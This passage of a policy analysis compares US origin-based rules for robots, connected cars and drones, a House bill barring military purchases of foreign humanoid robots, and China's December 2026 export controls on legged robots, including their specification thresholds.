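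That plan must specify new jobs, factory space and investment, and an officer of the company must certify the application. The company then reports progress every quarter. According to FindLaw, the technology reporter Sean Hollister criticized the form for having no questions about the product's security measures. This is a serious omission in a process meant to identify safe robots, because a company could complete the form without mentioning how its robot protects its signing keys. Officials may still examine security, since they can ask follow-up questions.

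### Cars and drones

Two earlier US regimes covered similar machines. The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 restricts cars whose communication or automated-driving systems have a specified link to China or Russia. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030.

Car makers and hardware importers file a Declaration of Conformity certifying that they have checked their suppliers and comply with the rule. They keep the supporting records and give them to BIS on request. BIS first proposed making companies submit bills of materials with their declarations, but dropped this requirement from the final rule.

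The vehicle rule depends on who controls a supplier, whereas the robot test depends on where the factory is. A German radio module is acceptable in a car but counts as foreign content in a robot, while a module made in Texas by a Chinese-owned company could be barred from a car but would count as domestic content in a robot. The vehicle rule also covers the origin of software, for which car makers rely on their suppliers' answers because it is seldom possible to tell from a compiled program who wrote it.

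The Defense Department goes further by testing drones for its Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft systems) list. Reviewers check a drone's ownership and critical components against US bans on parts from China and other adversaries, and specialists test its cybersecurity.

| Regime | Checked by document | Checked by technical test | Insider who could falsify the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC robot listing | Place of manufacture and cost of components | Radio emissions only | Purchasing staff, or the person who certifies the robot |
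| Connected-vehicle rule | Suppliers' links to China or Russia | No test required | A supplier that hides its owner, or the car maker's compliance staff |
| Blue UAS | Ownership and origin of critical parts | Cybersecurity of the drone | A maker that submits an unusually clean sample, or the assessor |

Blue UAS gives by far the best evidence of integrity, but only for the version the specialists tested, and a later update can add a flaw. The FCC's drone listing exempts drones on the Blue UAS list until 1 January 2028. Sidley points out that ground robots have no equivalent list, so a foreign robot maker with excellent security can't enter the market by proving it through a standard test.

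### The House ban on military purchases

The FCC listing doesn't stop the armed forces from buying foreign robots. On 22 July 2026, the House of Representatives passed a version of the annual defence authorisation act that would address part of this gap. According to Cleary Gottlieb (2026), the bill includes the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, which would bar the Defense Department from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China.

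The ban was not yet law in early December, when House and Senate negotiators still had to publish the final text. As described, it applies to purchases rather than all military use, and only to humanoids, so it might not stop a unit from buying a Chinese robot dog.

The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that a separate bill, also called the GUARD Act, would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries, with the aim of blocking imports.

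### Arguments for and against origin rules

Origin rules are easy for a government to apply. The FCC can refuse a new model without taking it apart or finding a flaw, and one rule covers thousands of products. Specialists had to do far more work to examine a single Unitree G1, and the company can change the robot's firmware the next day.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a better reason for the rules than individual software flaws. China accounted for about 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025, according to Barclays figures cited by the Associated Press. A government that controls most of the supply can withhold robots or spare parts during a dispute. It can also pressure a manufacturer on its territory to hand over data or send a malicious update, and the customer has no practical way to stop the manufacturer from complying.

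Moving production to the United States reduces the risk of a supply cutoff. It does much less to prevent malicious updates, because a Chinese company with an Ohio factory could still sign the firmware and run the cloud accounts in China. An ownership rule like the one for cars would address the risk of malicious updates more directly.

The main argument against origin rules is that they do little to establish a robot's integrity, as the Go1 showed. Technicians at a US factory can load altered firmware, and employees of a US company can sign it. Buyers who treat "made in America" as a security check may examine US-made robots less carefully, which would make insider tampering easier.

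The FCC's rule is therefore a reasonable way to encourage domestic production but a poor way to decide whether a particular robot is safe. Adding a security test like the one for drones would improve it considerably, at least for robots that enter hospitals, power stations or government buildings.

### China's export controls

On 30 November 2026, China announced its own export controls. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence to sell certain legged robots abroad. A Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), calls this a tit-for-tat response to the US restrictions. China's commerce ministry instead cites military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

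The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026), controls a robot that reaches any one of these thresholds:

| Property | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump length | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Climbing height | 30 cm | 80 cm |

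A robot also needs a licence if it works stably at 55°C or above or at −30°C or below, or if it has radio or satellite communication. The Chinese term for radio, 电台, usually means a radio set rather than Wi-Fi, but the announcement doesn't define the term.

The hardware controls exclude two-legged robots unless they can join together into a controlled machine, even though the headline mentions humanoids. The controls on software and technology apply to all legged robots, including humanoids. They cover robot operating systems, simulators and systems for training AI models. The announcement has no exception for security updates, so it is unclear whether Unitree will need a licence to send a new operating system to owners abroad.

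Joints need a licence if they are designed specifically for controlled robots and exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. The Ohio company's supply of joints might therefore depend on whether Beijing grants a licence. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) quotes the ministry as promising to approve applications that meet the requirements.

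Exporters must mark controlled robots on the customs declaration. For a robot just below a threshold, they must declare that it is uncontrolled and list its specifications. Customs officers can hold a shipment while they question the declaration. They can weigh a robot, but its speed limit may exist only in firmware. A maker could export a robot limited to 19 km/h and raise the limit later with an update.

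The announcement doesn't list the end-user records that exporters will need. It refers them to China's Export Control Law and its regulations on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These require a licence applicant to submit a certificate from the end user, or from a government body in the end user's country, that identifies the end user and the intended use. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the robot to anyone else without permission, and an exporter who learns of a change must report it.

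Such a certificate is only as reliable as the buyer who supplies it, as the allegedly false end-user statements in the Super Micro case illustrate. A foreign dealer could name a university as the user and then sell the robot to a weapons company. The Chinese exporter might notice if the new owner connected the robot to the exporter's cloud service, but the owner could keep the robot offline to avoid this.
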